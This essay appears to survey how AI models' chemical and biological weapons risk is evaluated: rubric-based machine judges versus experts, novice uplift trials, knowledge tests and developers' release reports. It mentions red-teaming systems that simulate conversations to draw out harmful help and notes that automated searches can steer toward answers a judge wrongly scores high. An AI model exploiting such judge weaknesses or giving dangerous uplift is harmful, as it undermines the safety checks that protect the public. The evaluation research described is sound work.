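When the scores differ, the fault may lie with the machine or with the wording of the rubric. For *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, the researchers had the machine explain its marks and then reworded criteria that it had understood differently from them. They stopped when the match with human scores no longer improved. The final correlation was 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria about how the answer delivered its advice, which are more subjective. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, typically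 goes through two or three rounds of revising its questions and grading guidance. (The agreement figure should come from answers that nobody used while rewording, since otherwise the rubric may simply fit the sample.)

The graded sample can also help a team choose its judge. For *LeMat-Synth* (2025), which extracts recipes for materials from scientific papers, experts in chemistry and materials science scored 80 procedures. The team then chose as its judge the model whose scores agreed best with the experts' scores.

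The machine can then grade everything else, though people still need to supervise it. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o used a rubric and graded examples, with human oversight, to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. Its agreement with human raters reached a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75, close to that between two people. When the researchers removed the context from its instructions and the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

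### The petunia task

A harmless task from AISI shows how a machine can misapply an expert's rubric. In *Long-Form Tasks* (late 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models for instructions to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The machine scores each answer from 0 to 10. To reach a score, an answer must meet every requirement for that score and all lower ones, and the machine stops at the first requirement the answer fails. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work, while a score of 5 or more counts as "feasible".

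This ladder avoids a weakness in the technician's list, where points earned elsewhere can offset a fatal omission. A separate partial-credit score records what else the answer got right.

The machine rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, the best model in the test, as feasible. Experts then regraded a small sample of the answers that the machine had called feasible, keeping closely to the rubric rather than using their own discretion, and lowered more than 70% of the scores. A common source of disagreement was a requirement to name the particular piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant. The machine was more willing than the experts to accept a generic description.

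The requirement was in the rubric, so the machine needed no more biological knowledge to get this right. Pencharz and colleagues could have stated that a generic description is wrong, or dropped the requirement if it did not matter. But they found such problems hard to foresee, and tended to discover them only when newer models wrote more detailed answers.

The 70% is not quite a false positive rate, because an answer could lose a point or two and still be feasible. The experts also saw only answers that the machine had passed.

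### RAND's two studies of biology answers

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested this approach on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a machine grader and used it to score 11 models on common laboratory techniques. In preliminary tests, the grader performed as well as human experts who used the same rubrics.

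The team wrote that a more rigorous study was needed to settle how accurate the grader was. It also wanted to improve how the rubrics handled clarity and the order of steps. Order matters because a rubric that only checks whether each step is present would give full marks to the rearranged wikiHow procedures that no longer worked.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, followed this up with 48 of RAND's biology questions, each with its own list of between 1 and 22 criteria. The small model Mistral-7B had written the answers. Three biologists with doctorates had graded each one, and the average of their scores served as the correct score. (RAND keeps the questions and rubrics private.)

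The study compared five ways of using a rubric:

- *Single rubric*: the machine gets the whole rubric and gives a score in one go.
- *List of items*: the machine checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the points.
- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in a more detailed and structured form.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model breaks a general rubric down into smaller criteria with different weights.
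- *DSPy prompt optimisation*: a program adjusts the grading instructions to reduce errors on artificial practice answers.

The researchers used the first three methods and DSPy on the biology questions. They used criteria decomposition only for school essays and HarmBench answers, where the rubric was not already a list of separate items.

### Measuring the distance from the expert score

The study's measure of error is the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the machine's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. For scales that start at zero,

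$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|m_i-e_i|}{s_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $m_i$ is the machine's score for answer $i$, $e_i$ is the experts' score and $s_i$ is the highest possible score. Dividing by $s_i$ makes it possible to compare a question worth 3 points with one worth 20.

Suppose the technician gives three drain-pump answers 2, 5 and 6 points out of 6, and a machine gives them 4, 5 and 5. The machine is off by 2, 0 and 1 points, so its average error is 1 point, or about 17% of the scale.

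A second machine scores the same answers 1, 4 and 5. Each score is one point too low, so its error is also 17%. But if the pass mark is 4, the second machine passes and fails the same answers as the technician, while the first passes an answer that would flood the kitchen, a difference the error figure doesn't show.

### What the 2026 study found

The errors on the 48 biology questions were:

| Machine grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | DSPy |
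|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

The simplest method worked best for the two larger OpenAI models, while the other three models did better when they checked one item at a time. The more elaborate methods mostly gave worse results. With only 48 questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 12.0%, runs from 8.6% to 16.3%.

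For comparison, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the same answers with the same rubrics. In the strictest analysis, which adjusts for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 percentage points below the non-experts' 14%, and the gap was not statistically significant. A simpler analysis puts the non-experts at 18.7% and the gap at 5.3 points, which is significant. (The 14% may be lower because, in an analysis with a separate adjustment for each grader, the baseline is normally one person's error and not the average of all three.)

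Dev and colleagues calculated that their study was large enough to detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about whether the machine was better. They call the human comparison a small, preliminary pilot. The differences in time and cost are much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded all 48 answers in 16 seconds for about 16 cents, while each research assistant took around four hours and cost $240.

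### Why matching non-experts is not matching experts

The machine graded as well as a research assistant who knew little biology, but both used a list written by experts. So the result mainly shows how well a reader without training can grade with a good list. That is encouraging for rubrics, but it doesn't show that the machine can grade like a biologist, and it is little evidence of how well the machine understands the subject.

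To test whether a machine scores as well as experts, researchers would have to measure how far one biologist's scores typically fall from those of the others, and compare the machine's error with that. A machine with an error of 12% of the scale is about as good as another biologist if biologists also differ by 12%, but well short of them if they differ by only 5%.

Using Mistral-7B also limits what the study can show. A weak model tends to leave things out, which is easy for a grader to notice, while a strong model is likely to mention nearly everything, so the grader has to find the one item that is slightly wrong. Also, if most of Mistral-7B's answers scored near the bottom of the scale, a grader that gave every answer a low score would have had a small error.

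The judges were fairly weak too. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they were slower, more expensive and harder to get repeatable scores from. A judge from late 2026 would probably do better on these 48 answers, but in practice it would also be grading much better answers.

### Evidence from law, finance and chemistry

*PRBench* compares machine judges directly with experts, which RAND's later study does not, though it does so in law and finance. Two experts and three machine judges marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, deciding whether each answer met each criterion. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.59 on the kappa scale. Two of the machines agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and the third at 0.54. The result is better evidence for machine marking because the answers came from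 strong models, although 0.59 is not a very demanding level to match.

Published results from chemistry are less encouraging. In *ProfBench*, machine judges decided whether answers met criteria written by professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it fails. The highest score was 90.2 out of 100 in physics, but only 70.2 in chemistry.

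More capable judges did not do better in chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 76.2 in physics and 69.3 in chemistry, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 90.2 and 68.2. If the main problem were a lack of chemistry knowledge, GPT-5 should have had a clear lead. The cause may be the wording of the criteria or mistakes in the human labels. Experts who repeated part of the labelling agreed very well (kappa 0.91), but that figure is not broken down by field.

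A machine may also apply some kinds of criteria much better than others. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), eight materials scientists and a version of GPT-4o scored 20 machine-written recipes for making materials on seven criteria. The machine's scores showed no significant agreement with the scientists' on whether the equipment was suitable or whether the recipe was feasible. The sample is small and the model is now old, but a danger assessment most needs to get feasibility right.

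*ChemExplain* (2026) later reported a much better result on a different task, which was rating the quality of chemistry questions for a benchmark rather than finding mistakes in answers. A machine agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.92 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect).

*FUSE* (2026), which evaluates dangerous capabilities, comes closest to the problem in red teaming. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for how well a model's defences had held and 50 answers for how harmful they were. The machine judge's harmfulness scores were closest to the experts' on the most harmful answers, where accuracy matters most. But the judge understated failures of the defences most when the experts considered them worst.

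### Ranking models and judging single answers

A machine judge can rank models well even if it is unreliable on single answers, because many of its errors cancel out in an average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well models plan experiments, compared a machine with two experts on one of its measures, predictive reasoning. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model, the machine's correlations with the experts were 0.86 and 0.92, close to the experts' 0.94 with each other. On single pieces of reasoning, the machine's correlations with the experts fell to 0.59 and 0.72, and the experts' correlation with each other fell to 0.65.

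This makes a rubric more useful for comparing models than for red teaming. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better at chemistry than the last one can put a fair amount of trust in the average scores. In red teaming, the important question is often whether one particular answer is dangerous, and a single verdict decides which prompt holds a cell in the archive.

Developers' own checks do not yet show how far machine grading can be trusted. For *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI had independent experts regrade some answers and compared their scores with the machine's, but the paper gives no figures for how well they agreed. Some testers also use expert judgement alongside automatic scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran scored knowledge tests for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and its scientists separately questioned a version of OpenAI's model without guardrails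 and assessed the answers themselves.

### Sorting conversations for expert review

Machine scores can also be useful without being final. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a system that the AI company Faculty developed with SecureBio. An expert chooses a topic, and ARES generates opening questions and simulates whole conversations with the target model. A machine then scores each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail and willingness to help, and gives reasons and citations. Experts can use the scores to decide which conversations to read, and they can continue any conversation by hand.

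Scores used to choose which conversations to read only have to put most of the worthwhile ones near the top. Seven biologists from SecureBio tested two open models, both with ARES and through an ordinary chat window. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand, although some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages.

The models generally got higher risk scores when the biologists used ARES, but not every increase was statistically significant. Scores rose most consistently for willingness, which is also the criterion that needs the least expertise to judge. The biologists had mixed trust in the automatic scores, and Clarke accepts that these need better calibration against human judgement. ARES also uses high-scoring conversations to guide its next questions, so, like other automated searches, it can steer towards conversations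 that its judge has wrongly scored high.

ARES scores every conversation on the same general criteria, which points to a difficulty in combining expert rubrics with automated search. Experts can list the contents of a correct answer only if they know the question, and an automated search keeps generating new questions. A fixed list of harmful behaviours, like HarmBench's, partly solves this, because experts could write one rubric per behaviour and use it for every prompt targeting it. But in an archive with broad categories, a category has no single correct answer for experts to describe.

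### What a rubric can miss

A high score does not always mean that an answer would work. In *LifeSciBench*, an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, the best model in the test, earned at least half the points on 109 tasks where it passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers are often plausible but miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete. The average score alone could therefore make the model seem closer to success than it was.

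Rubrics can also miss a wrong step in an otherwise correct answer. RAND's biology rubrics give one point for each listed item that is present, so an extra instruction that ruins the procedure doesn't lower the score unless it also affects one of those items. Similarly, a drain-pump answer could meet all six of the technician's criteria and score 6 out of 6, even if it also included an instruction to seal the new pump with a glue that dissolves its casing. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that machine grading with rubrics often missed subtle mistakes that made a whole answer useless.

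The rubrics in *PRBench* address part of this problem with negative criteria. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and +10, so a serious error can cancel out several correct points. But an expert has to anticipate each error, and there are usually far more ways to get a procedure wrong than right.

Another option is to give the judge a complete correct answer as well as a rubric. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) does this for ordinary chemistry. To test whether the judge would mark down errors but ignore harmless changes, the researchers planted errors in some procedures and made harmless changes to others, such as replacing a chemical's name with a synonym.

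An answer may also earn points by naming everything the rubric might reward. If only one of five possible methods suits the case, an answer that lists all five without choosing will include the right one. Length alone did not help much in *ProfBench*, where a setting that made GPT-5's answers 32% longer raised its score by only 1.1 points. But an automated search, unlike that test, selects answers for their scores, so it could come to favour prompts that produce long lists.

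The opposite problem arises when the experts did not anticipate a good answer. Pencharz and colleagues found that their grader gives a valid approach a low score if the rubric omits it, and that listing every possible approach takes experts a long time. In a danger assessment this could be a serious error, because an unusual but workable method would count as a failure.

Stronger models are more likely to find such methods, and they can also expose mistakes in the rubric. When OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* scored lower than an earlier model on a test of short factual questions, the company investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had revealed possible flaws in the grading rubric. Experts may therefore have to revise their criteria with each new generation of models, which would make a rubric more work than it first appears.

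## Whether expert judgement is a sound standard

A flaw in a rubric is a mistake by the experts who wrote it, and expert mistakes matter elsewhere too. Researchers check machine judges against human verdicts, and developers ask specialists whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Everyone in the dispute relies on experts somewhere, so it matters to all of them how often experts are right.

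### Agreement and correctness

Studies of expert judgement usually report how often experts agree, because there is usually no independent way to find out who is right. Suppose two repair technicians review instructions for replacing a drain pump, and both approve a step that tells the owner to tighten the screws as hard as possible. Both learned their trade on machines with metal pump housings, but this machine's housing is plastic. It cracks and the pump leaks, even though the technicians agreed on the step.

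If each of two experts is right with probability $p$ on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If two experts make yes-or-no judgements and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, they will agree 100% of the time, however often they are wrong.

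If an expert is right 90% of the time, a perfect machine judge would agree with that expert only 90% of the time, and a study that used the expert as its standard would count the other 10% as the machine's errors. A judge that made exactly the same errors as the expert would get a perfect score. So when a machine agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, as two machines did in *PRBench*, it may well be about as accurate as they are, but it could also be less accurate and share some of their mistakes.

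Asking more experts helps only with the mistakes they don't share. If one expert's score typically misses the true value by $\sigma$, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts typically misses by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

On an 11-point scale with a $\sigma$ of 2 points, averaging the ratings of four experts reduces the typical error to 1 point if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, averaging four experts reduces it only to about 1.6 points, and averaging a thousand only to about 1.4.

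Estimating $\sigma$ or $\rho$ requires knowing some of the true values. In the Amazon and Nemesys study, for example, nobody can check whether plans that the experts rated at 10% would have worked one time in ten.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In theoretical physics, people can check an expert's answer by repeating the calculation. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research problems from their own areas, each with a solution. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and the final answers were numbers that were hard to guess.

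OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong (the paper does not give the number). When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case the corrected solution matched the model's. If the model and the specialist had both made the same error, this check would have missed it and the answer would have been marked correct.

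Errors are much more common in some published test sets. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six of them, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, to which experts in many subjects contributed. In the runs used for the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the exam's 202 physics questions. The auditors attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, four to the grader and eight to the model.

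At least 43% of the physics questions were therefore faulty; the auditors did not examine the other 104. Many of the faults were ambiguities or missing assumptions rather than outright wrong answers. But Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

The mistakes are weaker evidence against expert judgement than they seem, because experts also found them. Those experts were examining particular questions in their own subfields, after a strong model had got an unexpected result. A contributor to a large test set probably also takes less care than someone assessing a possible weapon.

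The physicists could settle a disagreement by working through the problem again, but two chemists who disagree about whether a weapon procedure would work have no comparable way to settle it. If a machine judge disagreed with both chemists and was right, the evaluation would count its answer as an error.

### Models that outscore specialists

On some biology tests, the best models now score far above individual specialists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model's score excludes any questions it refused.

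The expert baseline of 21.6% is surprisingly low, but the scoring is strict. Questions of this kind list 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Experts who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between the two scores, 61% and 22%. If errors are independent, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get all five right about 22% of the time. A score of 61% corresponds to about 91% accuracy per statement. The difference between 91% and 74% is still large, but it is a fairer comparison.

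The test also differs from what a reviewer does in red teaming. A reviewer has the answer in front of them, can spend an afternoon on it and can phone a colleague. The model outscored virologists who worked alone under a time limit, and other virologists supplied the correct answers.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with experts on three longer tasks, including designing pieces of DNA that fit together and writing a program for a laboratory robot. The experts had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and no help from AI. The experts averaged between 20% and 33% on the tasks, and every model beat the median expert on all three. Some models scored 100% on two of them.

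These baselines are small, with 9 to 13 experts per task. The tasks also test both biology and programming, and some experts lost marks through programming errors. A molecular biologist who writes mediocre Python could do badly on these tasks and still be an excellent judge of a written procedure.

Averages over a whole test can also mislead. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer give useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which people also think matter most for real-world risk.

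A specialist may no longer know more than the model whose answers they are checking. This weakens the argument for expert assessment based on knowledge, but not the one based on laboratory experience, which these tests only partly measure.

### Near-experts and deep experts

However, there is evidence that machine judges agree more with people who know a subject fairly well than with people who know it very well. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied a machine judge that scores long AI-written research reports, mostly on computer science questions. They recruited five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree.

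In the "near-expert" condition, four of the five annotators assessed reports on existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and assessed the reports that answered them. The annotators ranked the reports, and the researchers compared each pair in the ranking with the machine's scores.

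| What the machine and the annotator compared | Agreement with near-experts | Agreement with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations supported the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

(A pair could also be a tie, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%.)

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the machine can imitate a general researcher but not someone with deep knowledge. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with dietitians and psychologists. But the overall figures come from small samples, 39 matches in 60 pairs and 43 in 75, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also differed in their questions and in one of the systems that wrote the reports. On relevance, the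 machine agreed more often with the deep experts than with the general researchers.

In a larger set of comparisons from the same study, two expert annotators ranking the same reports agreed 55.0% of the time. The machine agreed with annotators 51.6% of the time, so by this measure it was nearly as good as another annotator. The way a study counts ties matters a great deal, because agreement between annotators rises to 82.9% if one annotator's tie counts as half a match with the other's clear preference.

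Much of the disagreement was about what makes a report good. One annotator preferred reports that were relevant and had good coverage, while another gave more weight to the citations, and neither was wrong. Whether a chemical procedure works is a matter of fact, so we cannot use the 55% figure to estimate how often chemists would agree about one. The figure is more relevant to ratings of how "useful" or "dangerous" an answer is, where two chemists might accept the same facts and still give different scores.

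The researchers also showed annotators the machine's reasons where their relevance judgements had differed from its own. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their original answers at about the same rate, 15% to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to adopt the machine's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the question a matter of opinion. The study does not establish which answers were right, but a reviewer with only a fair knowledge of the subject may accept a machine's judgement too easily.

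### Judging research proposals

Models do worse when asked which of two research plans is better. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers read each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale.

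Other researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were hard to distinguish from random guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to dismiss, although the researchers' 77% comes from cases the team had selected for clarity. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. This means that experts in this field agree little about an ordinary pair of proposals, but a fair amount about pairs where someone feels strongly. Even on those pairs, the models mostly failed to match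 the experts.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so the researchers may have been wrong. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the model had done very little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both have judged better with more time.

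*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used a different standard and had a very different result. It gave models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem in AI development and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human attempt (a factor of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

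The two tests measure different skills, so the results don't conflict. A model could be good at learning from a series of experiments and still be a poor judge of a plan that nobody has tried. Researchers' opinions of a proposal may also be a poor guide to its value, in which case disagreeing with them isn't a serious fault. *TASTE* can't separate these explanations without data on how the proposals turned out. A human or machine judging an answer about chemical weapons is in much the same position, with a text to read and no experiment to learn from.

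### From written answers to what people can do

Even a perfectly accurate verdict on a text doesn't show what a person could do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research relies too heavily on fixed tests, outside annotators and red teaming, and should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm. Two uplift studies from 2026 measured this for novices in biology, and their results at first appear to be opposite.

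In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 people work on biology problems on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory. Ten had no scientific background and worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each typically did one long task under one of these two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

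Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Their accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices using models outscored experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2%, and novices without models scored 5.1%.

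In a larger laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet only. The participants did real laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of a procedure in virus genetics. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with about five without (6.6%).

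The trial found no significant difference on the individual tasks either. The closest to significant was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why the two trials seem to differ

The models don't explain the difference, since both trials used the generation available in mid-2025. (Both are therefore well out of date as measures of what current models can do.)

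Part of the explanation is that the laboratory result is imprecise. If models had doubled the share of people who finished, about ten would have finished instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size could easily fail to distinguish from chance. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Any benefit was too small for this trial to detect, but that does not show that models are useless for laboratory work.

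I think the tasks matter more than the statistics. In the computer trial, the whole task was to write an answer, which a model can do. In the laboratory, participants still had to handle the equipment, notice when something looked wrong and know what to ask about it. Many lacked those skills, and wrong replies from the models sometimes delayed them.

One of the computer tasks gave a similar result. For a long virology problem, every participant received the published paper behind the task, and the benefit of having a model disappeared. The group with models scored 53% and the group without scored 58%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already contained the information a model would have helped people find. This task is weaker evidence than the others because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help.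 If models help novices mostly by finding and explaining information, they will help less where the information is easy to get and the difficulty lies in the work itself.

Both trials suggest that scores for a model's own answers are a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it. In the computer trial, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Participants also had trouble telling good answers from bad. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

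Scores can also be too low. Liu and colleagues took their robot task into a real laboratory, where a person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a standard, harmless DNA kit and ran the programs it wrote. When a program failed to load, the person sent back the error message and the model corrected it. All three experiments produced the right DNA. This was a better success rate than in the simulated version of the task, probably because the model had not always tested its programs there, whereas in the laboratory it received error messages until the program loaded. An examiner who had marked the first draft would have underrated what the model could do with a helper.

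### Why chemical weapons have no such trial

Biologists can break a dangerous workflow into steps and test each with harmless material, because growing cells in a dish takes much the same skill whatever the cells are for. In a full trial for chemical weapons, participants would succeed by making a chemical weapon. The treaty ban and the danger to participants would each rule that out, and any ethics committee would reject it. Stopping the trial partway would still train dozens of novices in the early steps and leave a record of which instructions worked.

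A trial on paper is possible, like the Amazon and Nemesys study, but it leaves the experts' own estimates untested.

Experiments in lawful chemistry can provide some of the missing evidence. Novices could try to make an ordinary dye, some with a model's help and some without, and researchers could compare how many succeed. This would show whether written advice helps beginners in the lab, and with which kinds of steps.

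Laboratory results could test both expert and machine judges. In an invented example, chemists read 50 written procedures for making dyes and approve 30, and a laboratory then tries all 50. If 27 of the approved procedures work and 16 of the 20 rejected ones fail, the chemists were right about 43 of the 50, or 86%. A machine judge could read the same procedures and be scored against the laboratory results, so its score would not depend on whether it agreed with the chemists.

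It is hard to say how far the 86% would carry over to chemical weapons. The more a harmless task resembles making a weapon, the more it teaches people about making one, so the substitutes that researchers can safely use tend to be less informative. They also leave out what is specific to weapons, including the need to get materials and work in secret. Experts would probably do better on a substitute such as making a dye than on chemical weapons, because many chemists have made a dye but very few have made a chemical weapon.

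## What evidence should decide whether a model poses a chemical weapons risk

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though nobody can run the experiment that would show how dangerous it is. They have based that decision on very different evidence about chemical weapons risk, from a single multiple-choice test to the opinions of three specialists.

### A knowledge test as the main evidence

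In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and change it. The chemical weapons section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for one test, WMDP-Chem. Experts wrote the test's 408 questions about knowledge that a person making a chemical weapon might need, and left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish. Beam answered 62.4% correctly. The highest score in the comparison was 78.2%, from GLM-5.3, another open-weight model. If both models guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, Beam knew about 50% of the answers and GLM-5.3 knew about 71%.

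Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited". Under its safety framework, this means the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The company also considered an outside evaluation and the practical obstacles to misuse.

The reasoning is sensible for one release, because someone who wants help with chemistry can already download GLM-5.3, and a less capable model adds little risk. But the comparison can't show whether GLM-5.3 itself was safe to release. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, many small increases in capability can add up to a large one without any developer having to call its own model dangerous.

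Reflection also concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of "general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem can't support that conclusion on its own, because it contains only questions that were safe to publish. A model with considerable knowledge beyond the public literature could get the same score.

The evidence on biology was much broader and included tests with no equivalent in the chemical section. Reflection ran several knowledge tests, practical design tasks and a test of refusals. It also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education planned a laboratory procedure using either Beam or a rival model, and an expert scored their plans with a rubric. The trial had no group using only the internet, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either adds to a web search.

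### Why low and high scores mean different things

Making a chemical weapon requires the knowledge that weapons knowledge tests measure, but it also requires a good deal more. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, while a high score leaves the question open.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, distinguish between scores that "rule out" a dangerous capability and scores that "rule in" one. The difference follows from Bayes' rule. If $D$ means that the model is dangerous,

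$$P(D\mid \text{score})=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{score}\mid D)\,P(D)+P(\text{score}\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20%. A dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time because the questions are fairly easy. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%.

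The test becomes less useful as models improve. Once 95% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model poses a risk only from 20% to 20.5%, which hardly justifies running the test.

Reflection calls Beam's score of 62.4% limited, but in the chemical section it compares the score only with those of other models and with random guessing, and doesn't say what score would have changed the rating. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how a developer might set such a threshold for a laboratory test. The developer registers a threshold of 60% in advance, the score of a science undergraduate, and treats anything below it as strong evidence of safety and anything above it as a reason for more testing. That threshold can't be used to interpret Beam's score, because it belongs to a different, imaginary test, but the example shows the kind of information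 Reflection leaves out.

A low score also has to reflect the best the model can do. For WMDP-Chem, Reflection took Beam's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability of coming next, rather than having it write an answer. This prevents refusals from lowering the score, but it also gives the model no chance to work through a question first. Beam is built for reasoning, so it might well have scored higher with that chance.

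Easy tests can hide progress too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with only one correct option per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with the usual all-or-nothing marking, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original result could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

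### What other developers have published

Reflection's choice of evidence is one of several. The table's entries for Google and OpenAI come from the 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues compared. Both companies have released much stronger models since.

| Model | Evidence on chemical weapons | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection, November 2026) | WMDP-Chem | Answer key |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Attack scenarios that experts developed with the model | Three experts, using a rubric |
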